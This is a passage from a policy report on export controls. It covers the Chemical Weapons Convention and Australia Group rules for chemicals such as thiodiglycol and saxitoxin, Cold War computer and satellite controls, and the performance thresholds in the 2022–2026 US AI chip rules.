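The rules affect ordinary makers of inks, dyes and some plastics because they use thiodiglycol, which is one chemical step away from mustard gas. An ink company might use 15 tonnes of it a year.

The company must declare its plant if it used more than one tonne in any of the previous three years or expects to do so in the next. It reports to its own government, which informs the OPCW. Each year it files one declaration of what it made, processed or consumed and another of what it plans. A rival that never uses more than 900 kilograms a year files nothing.

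Fifteen tonnes is also above the 10-tonne level at which the OPCW may inspect. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours and come no more than twice a year. They check the company's declarations against its records, look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals and sometimes take samples. The OPCW's *Report of the Seventeenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) counts 42 Schedule 2 inspections with sampling, in 22 countries, between September 2006 and June 2011. The inspectors' instrument can show either everything in a sample (open mode) or only matches with a library of weapons-related chemicals (restricted mode). They used the open mode in 35 of the 42 inspections, so most of the plants, or their governments, seem not to have worried much about revealing trade secrets.

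If the company sells surplus thiodiglycol to a buyer in another member country, the Convention requires only that the two governments report the trade. The company may not sell the chemical to a non-member, except in retail goods and in mixtures containing 10 percent or less, which members have exempted. It can therefore ship pens to Egypt, which has not joined, but not drums of the pure chemical.

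### The Australia Group's lists

The same company may also need an export licence, even for a customer in a member country, because thiodiglycol is on the Australia Group's lists. The Group began after a United Nations investigation into the Iran–Iraq war found that ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons had come from several Western states. It started with 15 members and now includes 42 countries and the European Union (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Russia has never been a member. Members tightened their controls after learning that Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the late 1980s.

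The Group's five lists cover ingredients for chemical weapons, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal diseases and toxins, and plant diseases. Members also control unlisted goods when they suspect a link to weapons. Under a "no undercut" policy, they consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused. Their guidelines commit them not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons or terrorism, but each government judges which sales could.

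The Group's lists are therefore broader than the schedules, and how strictly its members apply them depends on how much they trust the buyer's country. In January 2012, for example, British officials licensed the sale of sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride to a Syrian company, which said they were for finishing aluminium window frames. Neither chemical is in the Convention's schedules, but both are on the Group's list because they can help make nerve agents. Officials revoked the licences that July, after the European Union tightened sanctions on Syria and before anything had shipped. Outsiders cannot be sure whether this stopped a weapons purchase or deprived a factory of materials.

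### The promise in Article XI

Article XI of the Convention commits members to the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and information for permitted purposes. It also forbids them to maintain restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and impede peaceful trade. Like Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article XI offered civilian benefits to states that gave up a weapon, but in this case a large trade in chemicals already existed. The OPCW also trains chemists and runs a chemistry centre. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry as benefit-sharing that AI agreements could copy.

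Iran is among the most persistent critics of how suppliers apply the article. Iran (2023) asked for an action plan to address gaps in its implementation, particularly export restrictions. Iran (2024) told the OPCW's council that members may not keep any restrictions that impede peaceful chemistry, including those in multilateral agreements. Iran did not name the Australia Group in either statement, though it is the obvious multilateral arrangement of that kind. Brockmann reports that developing states have renewed their criticism of all the export control groups, notably in three General Assembly resolutions that China put forward on the peaceful uses of technology.

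The Australia Group was formed because Iraq used Western chemicals to gas Iranians, but it now names Iran among the countries whose weapons activities concern it (Australia Group, 2026).

The Australia Group's legal reply, in *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC*, is that export licences carry out the Convention. Article I forbids the Convention's members to help anyone make chemical weapons, and Article VI requires them to ensure that nobody transfers toxic chemicals for banned purposes. A government could hardly meet either duty without checking buyers. The Australia Group (1994) argued that its licensing was also consistent with Article XI because the sole aim was to prevent help to banned activities.

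The suppliers have the better case on the wording. Iran's 2024 statement left out the phrase about incompatibility, which allows restrictions that serve the Convention. But in August 1992 the Group promised the negotiating conference in Geneva that it would review its restrictions, with the aim of removing them for countries that joined the Convention and fully complied. That November a British minister, Douglas Hogg, described the promise more narrowly, as a review to ensure that the Group's work was consistent with the treaty, and said Britain would seek to keep effective controls (Hansard, 1992). The Group reaffirmed its 1992 statement in 1994. Members still apply the lists to countries in the Convention, and updated the lists again in June 2026.

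Whether the Group has broken its promise depends on who decides that a country is complying. Its members judge the risks for themselves, so they can refuse orders from a country that admits every OPCW inspector. Suppliers have some reason for caution. In May 2026 the OPCW reported a significant find of undeclared munitions and chemicals in Syria, which joined the organization in 2013.

The Group also argues that its controls help trade, because companies sell sensitive goods more readily when officials have vetted the buyer. The Australia Group (2025) described legitimate trade as "protected and sustained" by its work. This is plausible for cautious manufacturers. But in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the Group's secretariat wrote that its activities do not hinder legitimate trade at all. That could be true only if every refused buyer had been working on weapons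 and no legitimate sale had been lost to delay. Australia (2026), which chairs the Group, made the more defensible claim that its lists strike the right balance.

### Saxitoxin

Certain plankton produce saxitoxin, a nerve poison that builds up in shellfish. People who eat the shellfish can die of paralysis within hours, and there is no specific antidote. The US Army isolated the poison in the 1950s and apparently loaded it into rifle darts, according to the OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014). In 1984 the United States proposed listing it in the Convention. Some negotiators thought it belonged in Schedule 2, but in 1992 the negotiators put it in Schedule 1 with the nerve gases.

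Food inspectors also need saxitoxin. In the late 1990s more than 30 countries tested shellfish for the toxins that cause paralytic shellfish poisoning, and the only internationally accepted method used mice. Laboratories compared a shellfish extract's effect on the mice with that of a known amount of pure saxitoxin, and the result meant little without this comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration and Canada's National Research Council supplied the pure toxin free or at cost.

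Under the Schedule 1 rules, both governments had to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before every shipment. In September 1998 the OPCW invited scientists to describe the effects, and its *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) summarises what they said. Deliveries that had taken days could now take six or eight weeks. Poisonous plankton blooms were unpredictable, so a laboratory that ran short during one might have to wait until after the danger had passed. Fishing companies also could not export their catch without a test certificate.

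Saxitoxin labelled with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was harder still to get. Researchers used it to develop faster tests and to look for an antidote. Supplies had stopped for every member that could not purify the toxin itself, and some research programmes, including some on antidotes, had halted. This is one of the clearest cases of chemical controls preventing civilian use, because the work was already under way, the researchers knew of no substitute, and the seminar traced the stoppage to the transfer rules.

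The evidence came from scientists who used the toxin and wanted the rule changed. Thirteen of them signed a statement that the notice period "puts at risk human lives", but the seminar's report does not count the halted projects or identify a death caused by a late delivery.

One supplier shipped saxitoxin in units of 0.36 milligrams, so anyone collecting a gram from diverted units would have needed nearly 2,800 of them. In one experiment, extracting a gram from nature took about eight tonnes of clams. The scientists suggested that transfers below 5 milligrams could meet urgent needs, and the members changed the Convention's annex accordingly. The OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) dates the change to 31 October 1999. Shipments of up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes no longer had to wait 30 days, provided that the governments notified the OPCW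 by the time of the transfer. Five milligrams, about 14 of the supplier's units, can be enough to kill someone, since adults have died after swallowing as little as half a milligram, but it is too little to be useful on a battlefield.

The scientists had asked for an exemption for urgent research as well as health needs, but the new paragraph covers only medical and diagnostic transfers. It also left in place a rule that no country may pass on a Schedule 1 chemical it has received from another, so a company that imports saxitoxin to make test kits cannot export the kits. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2009) records that the advisers discussed moving saxitoxin to Schedule 2 or lifting the rule for very small amounts. The annex, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, has no such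 exception. Laboratories have since turned to other tests and use mice less, but many of those tests also need saxitoxin as a reference.

### Research and medicines

A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it to the OPCW. To make more, up to 10 kilograms a year, it needs its government's approval, must declare the facility at least 180 days before starting and must accept inspections. Each country may make larger quantities only at a single small plant, with no reaction vessel bigger than 100 litres, and may hold no more than one tonne in total. A drug company that wants to go from 90 grams to 200 therefore has to plan at least half a year ahead. Most university chemists stay well below 100 grams.

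National rules can be stricter. Britain requires a licence to produce any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical, though the UK National Authority's *CWC Schedule 1 Licensing Regime* (2025) lists exemptions for some other activities, including ones for saxitoxin in shellfish tests and for medicines made from salts of nitrogen mustard, a blister agent that is also a cancer drug.

Applying the limits literally would have stopped some ordinary industries. Castor beans contain ricin, a Schedule 1 poison that makes up 1 to 2 percent of their weight. A mill that crushed 10,000 tonnes of beans a year would handle

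10,000 tonnes × 0.01 = 100 tonnes of ricin,

or a hundred times the limit for an entire country, even at the lower figure. Members exempted castor-oil mills from the Schedule 1 reporting rules in 2000. In 2009 the scientific advisers also proposed a narrower definition of ricin, to leave out modified forms that drug developers had designed to attack tumours. Some methods of making the painkillers pethidine and ketobemidone raise a related problem, because a Schedule 1 chemical forms and disappears again inside the process. There the OPCW kept the obligation to declare and sent staff to regional meetings covering 103 countries to explain it.

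### Trade with non-members and refused sales

The ban on selling Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty was partly meant to persuade them to join. American rules in the Federal Register (1999) gave exporters until 28 April 2000 to end their Schedule 2 sales to these countries. Some of the burden fell on people with no say in the matter, since a coastal country outside the treaty could not legally obtain saxitoxin from a member, even to test food. Fewer people are affected now, because only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside.

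Iran's most serious complaint is about medicine. In *Statement by H.E. Dr. Seyed Abbas Araghchi*, Iran's foreign minister said that sanctions obstructed access to drugs and equipment for Iranians whom Iraq had injured with chemical weapons (Araghchi, 2025). He gave no figures, and he blamed American sanctions and the European governments that apply them. Those sanctions have much wider aims than preventing chemical weapons, and the losses would continue even if the Australia Group disbanded.

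Farmers, who use chloropicrin to fumigate soil, could be affected next. Ukraine's allies accuse Russia of using it as a weapon, and in June 2026 the Group's members called for strict controls on chloropicrin exports everywhere. The Convention lets its members trade the chemical among themselves without a licence, so new national rules would add delay or paperwork for farm suppliers, although the Group has not estimated how much.

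Measurements of the wider cost are scarce. Gallagher and colleagues judged the costs of cooperative controls on chemical, biological and space technology "relatively low", but gave no figure. The Group's June 2026 statement does not include how many licence applications its members refused or how long they took to process the rest. BIS, the American licensing office, denied 2 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, but that figure covers every kind of export to every destination. The most useful figure for the Article XI dispute would be the refusal rate for listed chemicals going to civilian buyers in countries that belong to the Convention. Without it, neither Iran nor the Group can show whether the losses are large or small.

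### Why the industry backed the treaty

Most of the chemical industry supported the Convention. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, spent years in consultations on how inspections would work and then urged the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

Companies had several reasons to accept the ban. They sold no nerve agents, so they would lose no customers, and suppliers of Iraq and Libya had embarrassed the whole industry. The rules also applied to competitors abroad, unlike the American encryption controls of the 1990s, which let foreign rivals sell strong encryption that American software companies could not export. Negotiators also limited the number and length of inspections and set thresholds high enough to exempt many small users.

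If the United States had not joined the treaty, members would have had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with American companies in 2000. The industry's association said this would put up to $600 million a year in export sales at risk. That was a lobbying estimate, equal to about one percent of American chemical exports. Still, the industry that would have to pay for compliance thought it would lose more without the treaty.

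### How well the rules protected civilian use

The Convention arguably protected civilian users better than any other arms control treaty. No large branch of the chemical industry closed because of it. When its limits interfered with food testing, members amended them within about 30 months, whereas American companies waited most of a decade for relief from the 40-bit limit on encryption.

The controls did little harm to civilian industry partly because of the chemistry involved. Nerve agents have almost no civilian market, so banning them caused little disruption, while phosgene and thiodiglycol have large markets that no government wanted to close. A military programme also needs tonnes of a chemical, far more than a hospital holds. Saxitoxin was hard to accommodate because negotiators had put it in the schedule meant for substances with no civilian use, although it had a real one. This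 burdened shellfish inspectors and toxin researchers, a far smaller and less organised group than the manufacturers who had helped shape the inspection rules.

The claim is weaker for buyers in countries that suppliers distrust. The Convention protects their peaceful trade only if a government that may suspect them grants a licence. They can complain under Article XI but cannot overturn a refusal.

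## Limits on exports of computers and satellites, 1949 to 2014

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a larger and stricter forerunner of the Australia Group. It met in Paris to agree what its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Its lists included computers, software, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, all of which civilians also used. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but its members could block one another's sales, which the Australia Group's members cannot. A government that wanted to sell a listed item asked the others for an exception. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, CoCom granted thousands of exceptions a year.

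Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, a determined target gets much of the technology anyway, and the controls cause quarrels among the allies that have to enforce them. They wrote with the current American controls on China in mind and expect those to be harder to sustain.

### Why the lists grew

Some of the early lists made little strategic sense. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom at first banned even typewriters. By the 1960s the members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods, which Lind and Mastanduno think worked reasonably well in that decade. The embargo later widened again.

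Soviet military and civilian industry were hard to separate, which gave American officials a reason to control more. The Bucy Report of 1976, which shaped Pentagon policy, recommended controlling the know-how to design and make products as well as the products themselves. Know-how is harder than finished goods to classify as military or civilian. The report favored controlling even computers for commercial use, on the grounds that using them improved the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. That argument has no obvious limit, since it applies to any office that learns to use a computer.

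Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct. In 1982, after the crisis in Poland, the Reagan administration blocked equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Caterpillar had a contract to supply 200 pipelaying machines worth about $100 million. According to *Export Control Policy* (Hirsch, 1987), Caterpillar made 85 percent of Soviet purchases of such equipment in 1978 but only about 15 percent six years later, and the Japanese firm Komatsu took most of the lost business. This loss was not a cost of CoCom, because the United States imposed the pipeline sanctions on its own. But the sanctions damaged the reputation of American suppliers generally. A National Academy of Sciences panel that toured Europe a few years later heard repeatedly that companies were replacing American sources of controlled goods, and it thought the pipeline dispute had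 helped persuade them that the United States was unreliable.

Domestic politics also favored strict controls. Trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western firms had helped to equip, carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan in 1979, and officials became wary of approving exports that might cause similar embarrassment. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

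The allies resented Washington's decision to apply the pipeline sanctions to European companies that worked under American licences. The British government directed one of them, John Brown Engineering, to ignore the order, and the United States lifted the sanctions in November 1982. The United States was also the only one of CoCom's 17 members to control re-exports, the resale of its goods by foreign buyers. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a 1984 memo from inside the British computer maker ICL that complained of "technological imperialism" and suggested that Washington was using security rules to keep American firms ahead of their Western competitors.

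### Whether CoCom worked

The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology despite the embargo. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to acquire it through bribery, dummy companies and theft. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had collected about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

In the best-known breach, two companies in allied countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment in the early 1980s. A Leningrad shipyard used it to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. Hirsch reports a senator's figure of $17 million for the sale, a tiny fraction of the cost of finding submarines that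 NATO could no longer hear.

Galeev and Sastry nevertheless write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". The West kept its lead in computing throughout the Cold War, and Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern bloc. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

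The Soviet economy would have lagged even without the controls. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and adopting new technology put those quotas at risk. Several organisations often competed for the same machine. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had shrunk the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. That figure supported the Pentagon's case for tighter controls, just as Mountain's estimate supported the programme he ran. The two readings of CoCom differ less than they seem to, since Lind and Mastanduno accept that well-coordinated controls plausibly helped, and Galeev and Sastry call the results mixed. The controls likely caused some delay, but nobody has separated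 it from the delay the Soviet system caused by itself.

### The 1987 estimate of the cost

In January 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel published *Balancing the National Interest*, which contained the first serious attempt to estimate the cost of American export controls. Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff and NSA director, led the panel. Its members included a former defense secretary, a former deputy director of the CIA, and technology executives.

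In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a consultant, Finan, estimated that the export controls led to a direct cost of $9.3 billion and a loss of 188,000 jobs in 1985.

| Component | Billions of dollars, 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Companies' costs of administering licences | 0.5 |
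| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Value of licences denied | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

Most of the lost sales were to friendly countries. American companies needed licences for many exports to allies, and foreign buyers needed American permission to resell the goods. European and Japanese suppliers had fewer such rules, so customers had a reason to avoid American parts.

Finan began with analytic instruments because the United States had first loosened and then tightened its interpretation of the common CoCom rules for that industry, and the trade data showed the effect. The stricter interpretation had reduced exports by 7 to 12 percent. He took 10 percent as typical and applied it to every industry's exports to CoCom countries under individual licences. For other Western countries he used a higher rate, based on scores from interviews. He assumed half the rate for goods under bulk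 licences and a tenth for goods that companies could ship without applying. The estimated lost exports were $3.8 billion, $1.5 billion and $0.6 billion, for a total of $5.9 billion. To estimate lost jobs, he added the $1.4 billion of exports lost in the East and multiplied the sum by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars.

Finan called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate and thought it was too low because it left out, among other things, small firms that never tried to export. But only the figure for instruments came from trade data, and most of the extrapolation was based on judgement. The total also includes some money twice, because profits and research budgets come out of sales revenue.

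Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who oversaw the controls, called the panel's report "rich in assertion, poor in evidence", as Hirsch records, and said its members had a financial interest in the outcome. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out that national-security denials in 1984 had amounted to less than 0.03 percent of American exports. That does not rebut Finan, who attributed most of the loss to delay, paperwork and re-export rules. Finan's figure for denials in 1985 was also more than eight times Lichenstein's total for 1984, and neither author explains the gap.

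The Congressional Research Service argued in 2000 that lost exports overstate the harm to a country, because the workers and factories go on to produce something else. It put the country's loss at 5 to 35 percent of the lost sales. By that estimate, Finan's $7.3 billion in lost exports cost the country about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. The companies and employees affected still bore larger losses, and the calculation leaves out any lasting damage to innovation.

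The Pentagon's estimate of the controls' benefit was similar in size to Finan's estimate of their cost. It calculated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could obtain the restricted technology, and the United States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more on defence to keep up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the panel doubted these figures, and the Pentagon declined to supply the data behind them.

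If the Pentagon was even roughly right, the controls as a whole were worth their cost. But Finan found that 94 percent of licensed trade was in goods of low or medium military importance, and that controls on these goods caused most of the losses and added the least security. The government could therefore have cut much of the cost while keeping most of the benefit. It began to do so in 1987, but the discovery of the Toshiba sale then helped the officials who wanted tighter rules.

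### Computers and the first long trial of a performance threshold

Until the 1990s there were few supercomputers, and American companies made almost all of them. Japan was the other main producer, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales to other countries. Licensing officials decided which machines counted as supercomputers by their rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This rating was calculated from a machine's design, not measured while it ran.

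McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how the limit changed.

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer; exports above it needed a licence |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | China, Russia, India, Pakistan and others |
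| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones | The same group |
| 2000 | 28,000 | The same group, for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 | The same group |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same group |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. If chips double in power every 18 months, as officials then assumed, they improve only about a hundredfold over the same period. The limit had to rise faster because 195 MTOPS was already low in 1992 and because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine. The government set the 2002 figure to allow exports of a popular server with 32 Intel processors.

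The 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, and the United States would normally deny sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The difficult cases were in the third tier, where Washington tried to spare civilians by giving them a higher limit than military buyers. This depended on knowing who the buyer was. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute after a Hong Kong distributor sold it without a licence, and Sun got it back that November. Sixteen IBM machines reached the Russian laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Russia took two years to agree to move them to a commercial centre. Washington dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers in 2000.

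### Desktop computers and a games console

By 1997 many, and perhaps most, personal computers exceeded the 1992 definition of a supercomputer. That year an official of the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) told Congress that it had become impossible to control machines below about 7,000 MTOPS. GAO reported that a Stanford study for the government had already warned that such limits would burden the industry and achieve little. The official expected laptops to reach 2,000 MTOPS within a year, and video games perhaps soon after.

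In November 1997 Congress tightened the rules by requiring exporters to notify the government ten days before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Any one department could then require a licence. Officials also had to inspect the machines after delivery. The president could raise the notification level only after a six-month wait, so it lagged behind the speed of computers on sale in shops.

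Apple launched its Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie rates the 450-megahertz model at 2,775 MTOPS. A Federal Register (1999) notice four weeks earlier had raised the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, but the change would not take effect for about 180 days. For a few months, therefore, a desktop computer for designers fell under rules meant for weapons laboratories. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* calls this a ban, though the law required only notice and possibly a licence. Apple advertised the machine as a supercomputer, and probably gained more from the publicity than it lost in sales because of the delay.

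In March 2000 Japan's trade ministry imposed export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 because of what its components could do. The ministry acted partly because of the console's encryption and partly because its fast image processing resembled that of a missile guidance system. Anyone exporting more than $472 worth of such goods needed a permit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The console cost $376, so a traveller needed permission to take two abroad and risked up to five years in prison without it. Widescreen Review reported that Sony expected to receive its export permit and that company officials described the restrictions as little more than extra paperwork. By 18 April the ministry was simplifying the procedure, according to Hong's *Loosened Controls* (2000).

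The cost of the computer limits seems to have been modest by the end. In 2004 American companies sold China $780 million of computers and components, or 3 percent of their exports of such goods, and applied for licences covering only $35 million in computer equipment, software and technology. The limits had been raised by then, and demand might have been higher if buyers had trusted American supply. Inspections added to the cost. In early 2002 inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits, some to computers no longer advanced enough to control.

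The security gains are equally hard to find. Fast computers let a country simulate nuclear explosions only if it has data from real tests, so the limits could matter for Russia and China but much less for countries starting nuclear weapons programs. The designers of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, used a Cray computer rated at 958 MTOPS. GAO found that officials had never specified which military uses they wanted to prevent at each performance level and had raised the limits according to which computers were on sale.

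### Why the measure changed in 2006

Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and CSIS each recommended dropping MTOPS. The measure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the machine fetched data from memory and how fast its parts communicated. It also failed for clusters, because a buyer could link many legal computers into a system far above the limit. A House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this.

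In December 2005 the Wassenaar countries agreed on a replacement called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind scientific simulation needs, in trillions per second (teraflops). It then multiplies the speed of specialised vector processors, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and that of ordinary processors by 0.3. A cluster of ordinary chips with a peak speed of 2.5 teraflops therefore scored 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, which was the new American limit for third-tier countries. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the change into effect on 24 April.

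The new formula restricted ordinary hardware less, but it still compared theoretical speed with a fixed limit, as does the measure Washington now uses for AI chips. Critics had objected beforehand that it only replaced one measure of speed with another. CSIS thought no single number could describe a networked system and wanted to abolish the computer controls.

### Commercial satellites and the munitions list

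To launch a satellite, its owner has to hand it over to the rocket's owner. In 1995 and 1996 Chinese Long March rockets failed while carrying satellites made by the American companies Hughes and Loral. Both companies helped investigate the failures, and critics accused them of giving China know-how that would also improve its missiles. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up the Cox Committee to investigate. Before the committee published its findings, Congress voted to move commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's Munitions List, effective 15 March 1999. Encryption software had recently moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list.

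The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for munitions, treated a television satellite much like a missile and applied to its components wherever they ended up. A European manufacturer that used one American part needed American permission to export the finished satellite and could not launch it from China. Even technical discussions with foreign customers and insurers could require approval.

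European companies responded by designing the American parts out. Alcatel's space division, later part of Thales Alenia Space, sold "ITAR-free" satellites, and a Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. But American officials later decided that some of the satellites' components were subject to the munitions rules, and Thales gave up the product line in 2013.

According to a widely quoted industry figure, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Measured by revenue from all satellite manufacturing, the share fell less, from over 60 percent in the late 1990s to around 40 percent in the mid-2000s. The rule cannot explain the whole decline, since the first comparison starts four years before it took effect. Orders also collapsed worldwide after the telecommunications crash of 2000, and European manufacturers had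 become stronger competitors with government support. Operators order only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so each contract accounts for about five percentage points of market share, and a few can change the ranking.

The companies estimated smaller losses than the market shares suggest. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, space companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls. That was small for an industry that earned much of its money from the American government, even though the companies had a reason to exaggerate. Small component makers suffered more than the large manufacturers because they had similar compliance costs but far lower sales. Satellite operators lost less because they could buy from Europe.

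On the security side, the rule deprived China's launch business of Western customers for about six years, but it did not stop Chinese rockets from improving. They flew for more than a decade after 1996 without an outright failure, although supporters of the rule could attribute part of that record to the help China had already received. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who had earlier defended encryption controls, warned in 1999 that "a second-class commercial satellite industry means a second-class military satellite industry". He argued that the armed forces depended on the same factories, so lost civilian sales would eventually weaken the military too.

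In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could return to the Commerce Department's list without harming security. Congress gave the president permission to move them, and the main change took effect in November 2014. The most capable imaging satellites stayed on the Munitions List. The ban on sending American satellites or parts to China also remained, so a European company that wants to launch on a Chinese rocket still has to build its satellite without American components.

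## How the AI chip rules of 2022 to 2026 draw the line

On 7 October 2022 BIS set a performance threshold for AI chips, as it had for computers in the 1990s. It justified the threshold by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to improve military planning and autonomous military systems. When BIS tightened the rule a year later, it again said the purpose was to limit China's ability to modernise its military in threatening ways.

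The rule nevertheless applies to every buyer in China. A Chinese hospital, a bank and a missile laboratory all need a licence for the same chip, and in 2022 all of them faced a presumption of denial.

Exporters already needed licences to sell many goods to military users in China, but these rules work only if the seller can tell who the user is. American officials doubted that sellers could, because Chinese policy encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. The same AI chip can analyse X-rays and satellite pictures of an airbase, for customers who rent it by the hour. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, its distinguishability is about as low as it could be. Separate limits on computer exports to civilian and military buyers, introduced in 1996, had lasted only four years.

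### How the rules measure a chip

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, rates its H100 of 2022 at about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP.

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers but gets the same score, so a chipmaker cannot change the score by quoting the speed for a different number format.

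The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on essentially this scale and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes a second. To cover such chips, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective 17 November 2023. It dropped the data-rate test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (counting only the parts made with advanced transistors). Without a density test, a buyer could get round the limit by using more small, efficient chips.

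| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Stricter tier |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Stricter tier |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lighter tier |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lighter tier |

An exporter could ship chips in the lighter tier to China without a licence if it notified BIS 25 days ahead and BIS did not object.

The revision also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might travel, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with servers in a country where the chips would otherwise need no licence.

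### The RTX 4090

The 2023 revision included a consumer exclusion, which exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800, whatever their density, if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. Most gaming cards qualified easily, but Nvidia's fastest, the RTX 4090, did not. Nvidia rates it at about 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 330.3 × 16 = 5,285, about 10 percent over the limit.

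Nvidia's RTX 4090 was not a purely civilian product in practice, because it could train and run AI models. According to press reports in late 2023, Chinese workshops were stripping the cards and refitting them for servers.

Nvidia could have kept selling the RTX 4090 in China under the notification exception, which also covered consumer chips above 4,800. Instead, it launched a weaker version there in December 2023, the RTX 4090 D. The D has 14,592 processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the original. It performs about 294.2 trillion operations a second and scores 4,707, which is 2 percent under the limit. Nvidia said it ran about 5 percent slower in high-resolution games. Both cards use the same chip, which measures about 609 square millimetres, so the D's density is 4,707 ÷ 609 = 7.7. A data-centre chip with those figures would fall into the stricter tier, but the D does not because Nvidia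 sells it for games.

Players therefore lost little, since games ran only slightly slower and the official price was the same as the original card's. Small laboratories that used gaming cards for research lost more, because AI work depends directly on the speed that Nvidia cut. The next flagship card, the RTX 5090 D of January 2025, separated gaming performance from AI performance better. It kept all the processing cores of the version sold elsewhere but ran AI calculations about 29 percent slower.

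### Approved data centres and the Diffusion Rule

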